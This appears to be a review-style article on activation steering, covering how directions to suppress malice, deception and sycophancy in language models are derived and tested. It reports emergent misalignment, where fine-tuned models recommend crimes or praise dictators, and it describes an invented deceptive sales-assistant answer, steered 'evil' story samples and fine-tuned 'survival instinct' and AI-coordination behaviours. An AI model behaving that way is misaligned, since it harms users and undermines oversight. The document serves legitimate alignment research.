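# Where steering directions against misaligned traits come from

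## Steering directions and the traits they are meant to suppress

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while generating text. The model's weights, which are set in training, stay the same. Researchers have used the method to make models more honest or less prone to flattery, and to suppress the malicious character that a model can pick up from bad training data. Steering requires a direction in which to shift the activations. Researchers can obtain one in several ways, and two directions labeled "evil" may have quite different effects on a model.

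A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model that appears often in this research, has 48 layers. At each layer, it holds a vector of 5,120 numbers for each token, called the activation. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Anything an experimenter adds at layer 24 therefore reaches layers 25 to 48 and can influence the next token.

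Steering exploits this. If h is the activation at the chosen layer and v is the steering direction, the model continues its computation with

h' = h + αv

in place of h. The number α sets the strength of the push and its sign sets which way the push goes. When v points towards a trait, a positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative α should suppress it. A related operation, projection, removes whatever part of h lies along v, by h' = h − (h·v)v for a v of length one.

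A value of α is hard to interpret on its own because activation lengths vary between layers and between models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore divides the length of the added vector by the average length of an unsteered activation at the same layer. A result of 0.2 means the added vector is one fifth as long as the average activation.

### Malice, deception and sycophancy as measured behaviours

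A trait is a lasting tendency in a model's answers, and experimenters can show that they have suppressed it only if a score measures it. For malice, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, count an answer as misaligned if it shows "malicious intent to harm or control humans" or promotes illegal or unethical acts, but not if it only expresses a wish for more power. In their example, a user who needed money quickly asked for ten ideas, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that they had trained on wrong advice about car maintenance began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A second language model, the judge, grades each answer against a written rubric. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines its "evil" persona differently, as actively seeking human suffering out of malice and hatred. A direction built from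 that description targets more exaggerated malice than bad financial advice shows.

Deception is harder to score, since a false answer may be an honest mistake. MASK, the honesty test used in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), compares a model's answer to a neutral question with what it asserts when the prompt gives it a reason to lie. In an invented example, a model correctly states that a company has recalled a heater, but when playing the company's sales assistant, it tells a customer, "No, there has never been a recall."

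Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. If a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks for an opinion, a sycophantic model answers, "You're absolutely right, it is." Experimenters often test this by forced choice, comparing the probabilities the model gives to the agreeable option and the other one. Raj also had a judge rate free-form answers from 0 to 4, which is closer to what a user would see.

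### Models made misaligned on purpose

An ordinary chat model shows almost no malice, so a steering direction has little to suppress. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) measured 0% misaligned answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on their test prompts. After they fine-tuned it on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice, the rate rose to 40% on prompts outside finance.

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts how they trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*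 (2026) points out that benign versions of the harmful data sets do not produce comparable misalignment, which rules out further training alone as the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from a loss of refusals, which makes a model comply with harmful requests, whereas emergent misalignment changes behaviour across a much wider range of prompts.

Models made misaligned by fine-tuning are convenient for testing suppression because they give misaligned answers often enough to measure, the cause is known, and the model before fine-tuning shows what a full recovery would look like. The usual test models are fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested one model of each kind on 168 unrelated prompts, eight times each, and found that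 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the answers, respectively, were misaligned. Fine-tuning on insecure code produces fewer misaligned answers in models of moderate size. In Nadaf's own fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the rate was between 1.8% and 5.2% with insecure code and between 4.5% and 8.0% with the supposedly harmless educational version.

These models are artificial, which limits what tests on them can show. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the training early avoided it in most cases. The standard test models are trained with recipes meant to produce a strong effect. The kind of misalignment also depends on the training data. Wang and colleagues observed that models trained on insecure code more often mention a desire for control or violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice more often give harmful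 advice. A direction that works on one kind of model therefore still needs to be tested on the other.

Experimenters can test suppression of deception and sycophancy on ordinary chat models, which show both traits without misaligning fine-tuning, though the same test is hardly possible for malice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that Llama-3.3-70B scored only 56.3% on MASK honesty before any such fine-tuning and 46.2% after training on risky financial advice. Raj's four chat models averaged 2.29 out of 4 for sycophancy without steering.

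### Four sources of a direction

The source of a direction is the data and procedure that produce it. The oldest approach takes the difference between the average activations on prompts or answers that show the trait and on those that do not. A second approach trains a probe, a linear classifier that detects the trait in activations, and uses its weights as the direction. A third uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a very large set. Each unit, or latent, has its own direction. A fourth approach runs the original model and its misaligned fine-tune on the same text, then subtracts the original's average activation from the fine-tune's.

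| Source | Data | Labels for the trait | Second language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts or answers | Pairs that differ in the trait | Yes: one side of each pair counts as positive | No |
| Probe weights | Activations on examples with and without the trait | Yes, for every example | No |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | A large body of ordinary text, then prompts for choosing a latent | Not for training; choosing a latent usually takes trait scores | Often, to find latents that fine-tuning strengthened |
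| Fine-tuning difference | The same text for both models | No | Yes: the misaligned fine-tune |

The last column matters in practice because a developer who fears that a model might be deceptive does not normally have a second copy known to be deceptive in the same way. In the bottom row, the misaligning data set replaces the labels, and someone has to supply it.

### Effectiveness and specificity

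A good steering direction is both effective and specific. Effectiveness is how much applying the direction reduces the trait, and specificity is how little else changes. Neither is enough alone, since steering that reduces the model to gibberish also removes malice, while steering at zero strength has no side effects but leaves the trait intact.

Studies usually measure effectiveness by the share of answers in which a judge finds the trait. Nadaf's judge rates alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. These rates depend heavily on the questions. With the same kind of model, Betley and colleagues found that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. Rates from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

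The first check on side effects is the share of incoherent answers. Wang and colleagues increase the steering strength only while that share stays at or below 10%. Without such a limit, the trait rate is misleading, because a judge does not rate incoherent text as malicious. When Nadaf pushed an aligned model towards malice beyond the permitted strength, the measured misalignment rate fell, even though 87% of the coherent answers were misaligned.

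Finer damage shows up in the model's predictions on neutral text, which has nothing to do with the trait. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token with and without steering. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they part:

κ = average over neutral prompts x of KL( p(·|x) ‖ p_steered(·|x) )

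Factual accuracy is another common check, though the tests are sometimes small. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested its sycophancy directions on 16 facts and found no new errors, but it notes that the effect on general capabilities remains untested. Larger tests give reason for caution. Raj chose steering strengths that kept the loss on three standard benchmarks within three percentage points, then measured abilities that had not been used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points on average. The individual results are noisy because each setting used only 64 questions, and only 14 of 56 showed a statistically supported drop.

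Steering along a direction can also change traits it was not meant to affect. Raj steered one behaviour while measuring another, for all 42 ordered pairs of seven behaviours. Cosine similarity, which measures how far two directions agree (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated, −1 for opposite), predicted the spillover only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.29. It predicted practically nothing about the spillover's size when the sign was ignored. Two nearly unrelated directions can therefore still interfere, and only measurement can show whether they do. Weakened safety is the most important side effect to monitor, and *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites a finding that how much steering vectors weaken safety depends on their similarity to the refusal direction.

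### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose steering with a probe direction halves malice in one study, and steering with an autoencoder latent reduces it by three quarters in another. The difference may come from the source of the direction, or from the second experimenter trying more layers and steering more strongly.

Every source must get the same list of candidate layers and the same prompts for choosing among them, since a source with more attempts has more chances of a lucky result. The chosen layer can differ between sources. In Raj's experiments, steering worked best at layers 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama 2 and at layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5, and two directions in one model may also differ in where they work best. Raj scans all layers at one strength in each direction, examines the nine around the best one at nine strengths (including zero), and chooses the layer based on behaviour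 alone. He then chooses the strength that gives the largest behavioural gain while keeping the loss of capability within a set limit.

Raj then freezes the setting and tests it on new questions. When the permitted loss of capability was one percentage point, only 9 of 24 settings kept their behavioural effect and stayed within that limit on the new questions. When it was three points, 40 of 55 did. Raj notes that cautious statistics may explain part of the low result at one point, but checking a side-effect limit only on the tuning data is still a weak guarantee.

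Strength needs a common currency. Many studies give all vectors the same length, and Luo and colleagues explain why this falls short. For small pushes,

κ ≈ ½ α² vᵀFv  and  Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

where s is the trait score, ∇s is the direction in which it rises fastest, and F (the Fisher information) records how sensitive the model's predictions are to a push in each direction. Two vectors of equal length can have very different values of vᵀFv, so one of them may disturb the model far more than the other. Setting α so that κ comes out equal gives both the same permitted side effect, and what remains is the question of interest, namely how well each direction lines up with the trait. The equality holds only for the neutral text in use, though. Equal disturbance there does not guarantee equal damage to arithmetic or to facts.

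Random directions show how much any push of the same size would change the model's behaviour, and the change can be large enough to matter. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of steering in story generation, a single random direction shifted the target behaviour by 6.58 and 7.81 percentage points at the two highest strengths, so testing one random direction is not enough. Luo and colleagues tested 320, each with the same κ as a direction against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. The real direction moved the score by 4.23, more than any of the random ones, but one in twenty random directions moved it by at least 2.35, over half as much.

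Another, stricter control kept the original pairs of examples but randomly flipped which side of each pair counted as positive. Four of the 320 directions produced this way beat the real one. All four had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, so the shuffling had by chance rebuilt much of the original direction. Shuffled labels are therefore a demanding but somewhat contaminated control, and are best reported alongside plain random directions.

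### Inducing a trait and suppressing it

An experimenter can add a direction to the original model and see whether malice appears, or subtract it from a misaligned model and see whether malice goes away. Ustaomeroglu and Qu call these tests "induce" and "repair" and require every latent they select to pass both. Many studies run only the induce test, which does not show that subtracting the direction would repair a misaligned model.

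A direction v that makes an aligned model malicious may not suppress malice in a misaligned one, because a trait can have several routes to expression. The misaligned model may also be using routes other than v, and its altered weights still act at every layer, including those after the point of steering. Incoherent output also lowers the malice score, which makes induced malice harder to detect but can make suppression appear to have worked. Evidence of suppression therefore needs stricter controls for coherence.

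Nadaf ran both tests with the same small set of directions, computed from contrasting prompts in the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Adding them to that model raised misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4%, compared with 27.7% for the misaligned fine-tune he used as a reference, and at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. Projecting them out of the misaligned model as it generated answers removed only 36.0% of its misalignment (95% interval 16.6% to 51.9%), while a random control removed none. The operations are not exact opposites, because an experimenter can increase the strength of an addition, but a projection can only remove the component that is present. Nadaf leaves open whether the remaining misalignment works through other mechanisms or the projection was too weak. Although he tested only one model, the addition result alone would have suggested a much larger effect from removal.

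Reversing the sign of a steering direction can increase the trait it is meant to suppress. In Raj's free-answer tests, sycophancy changed as the equation suggests, falling from 2.29 to 1.35 with negative steering and rising to 2.77 with positive steering. But hallucination, the invention of facts, rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with both negative and positive steering, although Raj had chosen the directions and strengths because they worked in forced-choice tests.

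Work on fine-tuning differences has the same gap in its evidence. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses such differences to induce broad misalignment by steering. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) subtracts a vector of the same kind from a misaligned model, which moderately reduces the misalignment. At some layers, steering too strongly disrupted the output instead of suppressing the misalignment further.

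## Directions from contrasting prompts and answers

Deriving a steering direction from contrasting text takes the least compute, because it needs no extra training and no second model. The direction is a difference of means, the average activation on text with the trait minus the average on text without it. It contains every average difference between the two sets of text, so most of the effort goes into choosing the texts.

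### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, gave the method its standard form. They start from multiple-choice questions in which one option shows the behaviour and the other its opposite. A question about corrigibility, the willingness to accept changes by developers, proposes that the model use more slang and asks for its consent. Answer A is yes and answer B is no. They append A to one copy of the question and B to another, run both through the model, and record the activation at the answer letter. The direction at a given layer is the average difference:

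v = average over questions q of [ a(q, letter that shows the trait) − a(q, other letter) ]

The model tends to continue with text that fits the answer letter already in the prompt, although it didn't choose that letter. When Panickssery and colleagues had it continue after the letter for a sycophantic answer, it generated reasons for agreeing with the user, even where it would normally disagree.

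Because both copies contain the same question, its topic and wording cancel in the subtraction. A single token then carries the entire contrast, as *AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes. This is a problem because activations at A and at B form separate clusters whatever the question is about. The effect of the letter averages out if A shows the trait in half of the questions, but if A shows it more often, the vector also contains a preference for the letter A. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) removes the difference in letters by ending both prompts of a pair in the same answer token. Swapping the order of the options is one way to do this.

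Panickssery and colleagues chose a layer by testing every one, adding the vector in one run and subtracting it in another. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in Llama 2 7B Chat, while layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the 13B version. During generation, they applied the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

Their results for sycophancy were mixed. On open-ended questions, GPT-4's rating of the 7B model's sycophancy fell from 0.58 to 0.26 when they subtracted the vector and rose to 1.26 when they added it, but the model had little sycophancy to remove at the start. On multiple-choice questions, the 13B model gave the sycophantic answer an average probability of 0.63. Subtracting the vector lowered this to 0.56, but adding it also lowered it, to 0.60. Subtracting the vector also reduced the probability of the correct answer on general-knowledge questions from 0.63 to 0.58.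 Panickssery and colleagues regard such changes as insignificant, though subtracting a behaviour's vector lowered this probability for six of their seven behaviours.

### The persona-vector recipe

Multiple-choice questions work poorly for malice, which shows mostly in a model's longer answers. In July 2025, Chen and colleagues published an automated method for finding "persona vectors", which many later studies have reused. The method needs only a description of the trait, from which a language model can write the prompts, the questions and a rubric for the judge.

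The prompts are system prompts, instructions that a chat model receives before the conversation begins. They come in pairs, one asking for the trait and the other for its absence. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) applies the method to styles of reasoning and pairs "Respond like a strategic planner" with "Do not plan or outline." *Steering at the Source* describes the standard version, which has five such pairs and 20 questions likely to bring out the trait. The model answers every question under each of the ten prompts, giving 200 answers.

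A judge then filters the answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) keeps an answer to a trait prompt only if it scores at least 50 for the trait, and an answer to an opposing prompt only if it scores below 50. Both must also score at least 50 for coherence. The filter matters especially for malice, because a safety-trained model may refuse to play a villain, and its refusals would otherwise be averaged in with the malicious answers.

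The experimenter averages the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers and subtracts:

v_l = ā_l(Y⁺) − ā_l(Y⁻)

Here Y⁺ and Y⁻ are the answers under the two kinds of prompt, and ā_l is their average activation at layer l. For models that reason before they answer, *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* leaves the reasoning out of the average. The next section discusses the consequences of using answer tokens rather than prompt tokens.

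This produces one vector per layer. Chen and colleagues tested every fourth layer and kept the most effective. For malice and sycophancy, that was layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The recipe makes it possible to produce a vector for a new trait with very little effort. But two sets of freely written answers can differ in many more ways than two answer letters can.

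### What the difference contains besides the trait

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with malice on the first axis and theatrical tone on the second. Evil answers average (3, 2) and ordinary ones average (1, 1), so the difference of means is (2, 1). Subtracting this direction removes tone as well as malice. Harmless answers in an equally theatrical tone average (1, 2). Using them in place of the ordinary answers gives a difference of (2, 0), and subtracting that removes only malice.

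| Answer | Before steering | After subtracting (2, 1) | After subtracting (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theatrical villain | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Calm harmful advice | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Ordinary answer | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) |

The unmatched vector turns the answers of theatrical villains into ordinary ones, so testing it only on those answers would miss its flaw. On calm harmful advice, which is closer to what a model fine-tuned on bad financial tips produces, it removes the malice but leaves the answer flatter than an ordinary one. Both vectors also push an innocent answer below the normal level of malice, because this kind of steering applies the same shift to every answer.

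The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.89, so a high similarity to a clean direction doesn't prove that a vector is clean. A real model has thousands of dimensions and no labelled axes, so the experimenter can't read off the tone component and has to control the text instead.

Tone is a real concern for malice. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) prints samples from a model steered towards evil.

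In one steered sample from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, the prompt mentions a person who discovers a flaw in a system, and the model continues with a man who longs to "wreak havoc on the entire world" and sees absolute power one button away. Another sample, which the judge scored 94.8 out of 100 for evil, describes a psychopath who tortures and murders for fun. These samples show only what the vector induces, but they suggest that it points towards a melodramatic villain. An experimenter could match tone by contrasting such a villain with an equally melodramatic hero.

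Answer length can affect the vector because activations are averaged over answer tokens. Activations change as an answer moves from its opening to the argument and closing remarks. If the evil answers are longer, their average includes more late tokens, so the vector partly encodes position in the answer. Cutting both answers to the same number of tokens removes this difference.

Obedience to the system prompt is harder to match between the two sides. If only the evil side had a system prompt, the vector would represent the presence of an instruction as well as malice. Opposing prompts partly solve this by giving both sides an instruction to follow. But only the evil side has to override the model's safety training, and the judge's filter increases this imbalance by discarding the answers in which the model refused. Subtracting such a vector could therefore make a model more inclined to refuse,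 which lowers its malice score without necessarily changing its character. Even contrasts for harmless traits can be mixed up with refusal. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the direction for conscientiousness in Llama-3.1-8B points away from refusal, and that steering the model towards a conscientious and agreeable persona produced unsafe answers in 81.8% of cases.

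The recipe uses the same 20 questions for both sides, so the topic largely cancels out. It also uses five prompt pairs, which dilutes the quirks of any one wording, but neither step matches the two sides on tone.

### Why some behaviours resist a single direction

Careful matching doesn't guarantee a useful vector. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested contrastive activation addition on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. They computed each vector from 250 questions at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and tested it on 500 others. They measured the gap between the two answers' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Adding the vector moved this gap in the intended direction on average, but moved it the wrong way for about a third of the questions. That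 share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

Two geometric properties of the training activations predict how well a behaviour responds to steering. One is directional agreement, the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. For instance, (2, 3) and (2, −3) average to (2, 0), which is little more than half as long as either. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's 2025 master's thesis, measures this cancellation by dividing the length of each difference by the length of the vector. The ratio centres near 2 for the most steerable behaviours and averages more than 4 for the least steerable.

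The other property is how cleanly the activations with and without the behaviour separate along the steering direction. Braun projects them all onto that line and computes

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √( ½ (s₊² + s₋²) )

where m₊ and m₋ are the two means and s₊² and s₋² the two variances. A high d′ means that the groups barely overlap, so one fixed shift can carry most activations from one group to the other. Both properties correlated significantly with the size of the effect and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way. In the six most steerable sets, between 9.5% and 22.5% moved the wrong way, depending on the type of prompt that produced the vector. In the six least steerable, the share was around half, and some vectors had the opposite of the intended effect even on average.

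The model's activations still contain the distinction for these behaviours. Braun found that linear classifiers could separate the two groups with little or no overlap even where the difference of means could not. This matters for directions taken from probe weights.

Braun compared seven ways of building the pairs, with and without instructions, worked examples and an answer already in place. No type of prompt clearly steered better than the others, although the resulting vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Adding more pairs also has limited benefit, since about 150 are enough for a stable vector in most of the sets.

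A finding relevant to persona vectors is that when the pairs contained instructions but no ready-made answer, their differences agreed so closely that ten pairs usually gave nearly the same vector as the full set. But those vectors did not steer better. A plausible explanation is that the pairs agreed partly because they shared an instruction. High agreement can therefore come from a consistent confound, so it is a safer guide for comparing behaviours under one prompt format than for comparing formats.

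These results come from multiple-choice answers by a single model released in 2023. The effect sizes are for adding the vector, not subtracting it, though Braun's ranking of behaviours uses both positive and negative strengths. Still, an experimenter can compute agreement and separation before steering anything, so they provide an early warning with little effort.

### Persona control in a few attention heads

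Steering can have side effects because the direction is poor, and perhaps also because of where it is applied. Within each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a second network, the MLP, processes each token separately. The attention step has several heads that work in parallel, and their outputs are added together before they enter the residual stream. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa and colleagues suspected that steering the residual stream damages text because the stream mixes the persona with everything else the model is computing.

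They computed a difference of means at the output of each attention step and each MLP for six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a chronically helpless character. In the residual stream, the persona direction changed sharply at one attention step, in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and then stayed nearly constant. They scored each head in that step by the dot product of its contribution to the persona and the total contribution of all heads. In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six personas.

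When Qwen had a system prompt to adopt the persona, disabling its high-scoring heads sharply reduced the trait, while disabling random heads did not. Coherence and general knowledge stayed stable.

To test suppression, Izawa and colleagues again used a prompt to induce the persona, then subtracted the vector at different places. They compared how far subtracting at each place could reduce the trait while keeping coherence at 80 or more out of 100. In Llama, subtracting at the three heads worked best for all six personas. For the humorous persona, it scored 100 out of 100, compared with 40.7 at the usual place in the residual stream after the MLP. But for amplifying evil, sycophancy or hallucination in Llama, steering the residual stream after the attention step worked better than steering the heads.

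Their tests also show that a stable score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge commonly used to check for side effects, is weak evidence that a steered model still writes coherently. MMLU scores moved by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. Pushing a model towards a persona reduced coherence sooner and more steeply than pushing it away, though excessive suppression also harmed coherence.

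The same heads serve both malice and humour, which complicates suppressing malice alone. Izawa and colleagues call them "style modulation heads", and a vector applied there may mainly change how strongly the model takes on any character. The heads may also be cleanly localized only in smaller models, since Izawa and colleagues found them spread over several layers in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

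### Misalignment acquired in training

Every evil answer in the persona-vector recipe comes from a model following an instruction to be evil. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice has no such instruction, and its harmful answers may depend on different internal changes. Subtracting the prompted direction could then target role-play rather than the cause of those harmful answers.

*Steering at the Source* used prompts to induce the personas in its suppression tests, so those results cannot resolve this objection. The test questions were new, but the prompts were the same kind used to derive the vector.

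In Nadaf's removal test, described in the previous section, removing the prompted directions eliminated just over a third of the trained misalignment, so prompted and trained malice overlap only partly.

In an older and more varied test, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to choose answers that show a behaviour, then subtracted the vector for that behaviour while the model answered open-ended questions. The last column of the table below compares the resulting drop in the behaviour with the rise that fine-tuning had caused.

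| Behaviour | Original model | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, vector subtracted | Share of the rise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.26 | 3.66 | 2.44 | 36% |
| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 6.49 | 6.00 | 13% |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 5.12 | 4.14 | 53% |
| Preference for immediate reward | 1.65 | 3.50 | 0.38 | More than all |
| Survival instinct | 4.75 | 8.86 | 8.33 | 13% |
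| Refusal | 4.62 | 5.34 | 5.42 | None |

Sycophancy is missing from the table because fine-tuning did not raise it on open-ended questions. The test favours the vectors, since the same multiple-choice data was used for both fine-tuning and steering. Even so, the vectors removed about half of the rise or less in four of the six cases, and none of it in a fifth case. But Panickssery and colleagues used only one strength here, and stronger steering might have removed more. None of these models had emergent misalignment, so the table is evidence about trained behaviour in general and only indirectly about malice.

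Defenders of prompted directions can reply that training often reuses what a model already has. Panickssery and colleagues computed vectors in the pretrained Llama 2, before any chat or safety training, and these also steered the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15. If directions still work after that much training, they may also work after a short fine-tuning on bad advice. Nadaf's induction result fits this view, though it does not show that the fine-tuned model relies only on such directions.

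A direction can also help without exactly matching the trained change. Braun's vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions but steered about equally well, and *Playing Devil's Advocate* reports that vectors for sceptical roles, made without sycophancy data, reduce sycophancy. These results weaken the case that a direction will have no effect if it differs from the trained change, but they don't show how much misalignment would remain after steering.

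The most direct remedy is to stop prompting the model to act misaligned. An experimenter who already has a misaligned model can let it answer ordinary questions without a system prompt, have a judge sort the answers, and contrast the harmful ones with the harmless ones. The average for the harmful answers then reflects the misalignment the experimenter wants to remove. However, the method requires a model that gives harmful answers often enough to provide examples.

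## Which text and which token the activations are read from

After collecting malicious and harmless answers, an experimenter must decide which activations to average. Contrastive activation addition uses those at a single answer letter, and persona vectors use those at every token of a free-form answer. In both cases, the trait is already visible in the text where the activations are read. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, argue that the most useful activations often come earlier, just before the model produces the behaviour.

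The comparison kept the steering procedure fixed and varied only the source text and the readout, the rule for which tokens count. The source text was a prompt, a prompt with its answer, or the answer alone. For a target such as "use many emojis", the prompt contains an instruction to write in that style and an ordinary question about evening habits, and the answer recommends stretching and tea, with an emoji after each. The readout was either the activation at the last token or the mean activation over all tokens in the text.

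Ye and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT towards 20 targets in four families: mentioning an everyday thing such as dogs or coffee (11 targets), adopting a mood or style (7), refusing every question (1) and giving absurdly wrong answers (1). They built each direction from 16 source prompts and tested it on unrelated questions such as "What supports creativity?" A judge counted an answer as a success only if it showed the target and remained readable, so an answer like "cat cat cat" failed.

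For each combination of text and readout, they built directions by up to five methods, including the difference of means, sparse autoencoder latents, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the line along which a set of activations varies most. They searched over layers and strengths, kept the best score for each method, and averaged these scores over methods and families.

| Source text | Readout | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Average |
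|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last token | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt only | Mean | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt with answer | Last token | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt with answer | Mean | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | Last token | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
| Answer only | Mean | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

Steering directions work best on average when the activations are read from the last token of the prompt. Adding the answer and reading the new last token instead cuts success by almost half. Directions taken from the answer alone work worst, even though the answer clearly shows the behaviour.

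The prompt-only source's lead over the prompt with its answer is less reliable than the averages suggest. In Gemma, the only model with published scores for each method, the lead comes entirely from the autoencoder latents and from PCA without negative examples. With the difference of means, the prompt with its answer scored 0.786 using mean readout, and the prompt alone scored 0.767 using last-token readout. On the mood and style targets alone, the scores were 0.969 and 0.934 respectively. An experimenter who uses the difference of means therefore has good reason to keep the prompt with the answer, but these scores give little reason to drop the answer.

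### Before and after the behaviour appears

Ye and colleagues explain the pattern by what the model is doing at each token. At the end of a prompt, the model has processed the instruction and the question and is about to act on them. They call the activation there an execution-boundary state. Activations read after the behaviour appears in the text may only record that it happened. A classifier could detect the behaviour from those activations, but adding them to another conversation might not make the model repeat it.

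To test this, they wrote prompts that stop partway through an answer, just before the target would appear. A prompt for the target "dog" ends with "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". When an instruction and three worked examples preceded the unfinished answer, success rose to 0.389 in Llama, 0.640 in Qwen and 0.625 in Gemma, higher than in any row of the table.

With the worked examples but no instruction, however, it was only 0.160, 0.201 and 0.281, hardly better than averaging over the answer alone. These prompts also stop just before the behaviour, so the token's position can't be the whole explanation. Ye and colleagues suggest that examples alone may not reliably put the model in the intended state. Much of the improvement may come from the explicit instruction.

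A model halfway through a cheerful answer is also about to write more cheerful text, so a style target can't cleanly separate the state before writing something from the state after it. Ye and colleagues therefore used 16 relation tasks, such as giving the antonym of a word or the capital of a country. After "big", the model has to work out the answer "small", and once "small" appears in the text, that computation is over. They scored the output by matching it against the correct answer, without a judge. Directions from the last token before the answer steered far better in all three models than directions averaged over a completed pair.

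This is the clearest evidence for their account, but the completed and unfinished pairs differ in more than timing. The completed pairs use the mean readout, while the unfinished pairs use the last token. The completed pairs also lack the instruction and worked examples that specify which relation to apply.

Ye and colleagues ran the second test to find out why answers work at all as a source. They used PCA on the differences between positive and negative examples to get a direction u from the unfinished prompts, then projected u out of a vector v averaged over text containing answers. If v steers because some of the tokens it was averaged over come just before more of the same behaviour, removing u should weaken its effect.

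| Source of v | Model | Success before | Success after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with answer | Gemma | 0.521 | 0.305 | 0.216 |
| Prompt with answer | Qwen | 0.527 | 0.334 | 0.193 |
| Prompt with answer | Llama | 0.231 | 0.149 | 0.082 |
| Answer only | Gemma | 0.281 | 0.208 | 0.073 |
| Answer only | Qwen | 0.193 | 0.123 | 0.070 |
| Answer only | Llama | 0.119 | 0.087 | 0.032 |

Success fell in every case, but 59% to 74% of it remained. Either u captures only part of what the model computes before it answers, or the answer tokens contribute something more. The test also lacks a control that removes a different direction, with the same overlap, from v. Because u itself induces the target well, removing it might weaken any vector that induces the target.

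### What else the last token holds

The activation before an answer also contains the topic of the question, the chat format and whatever the model needs to finish the current sentence. To measure how much of it is unrelated to the target, Ye and colleagues deleted the instruction and worked examples from the unfinished prompts, leaving only the final question and the opening of its answer. The last-token activations with and without the deleted material had a cosine similarity of 0.82 in Qwen, 0.77 in Gemma and 0.55 in Llama.

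They then subtracted one from the other, a procedure they call tail subtraction:

s̃ᵢ = h(full prompt i, last token) − h(tail of prompt i, last token)

The steering direction is the average of these differences, or their leading principal component. In tail subtraction, the subtracted text has the same ending, word for word, whereas an ordinary contrast subtracts activations from other prompts with neutral instructions, which may end in different questions and half-finished sentences.

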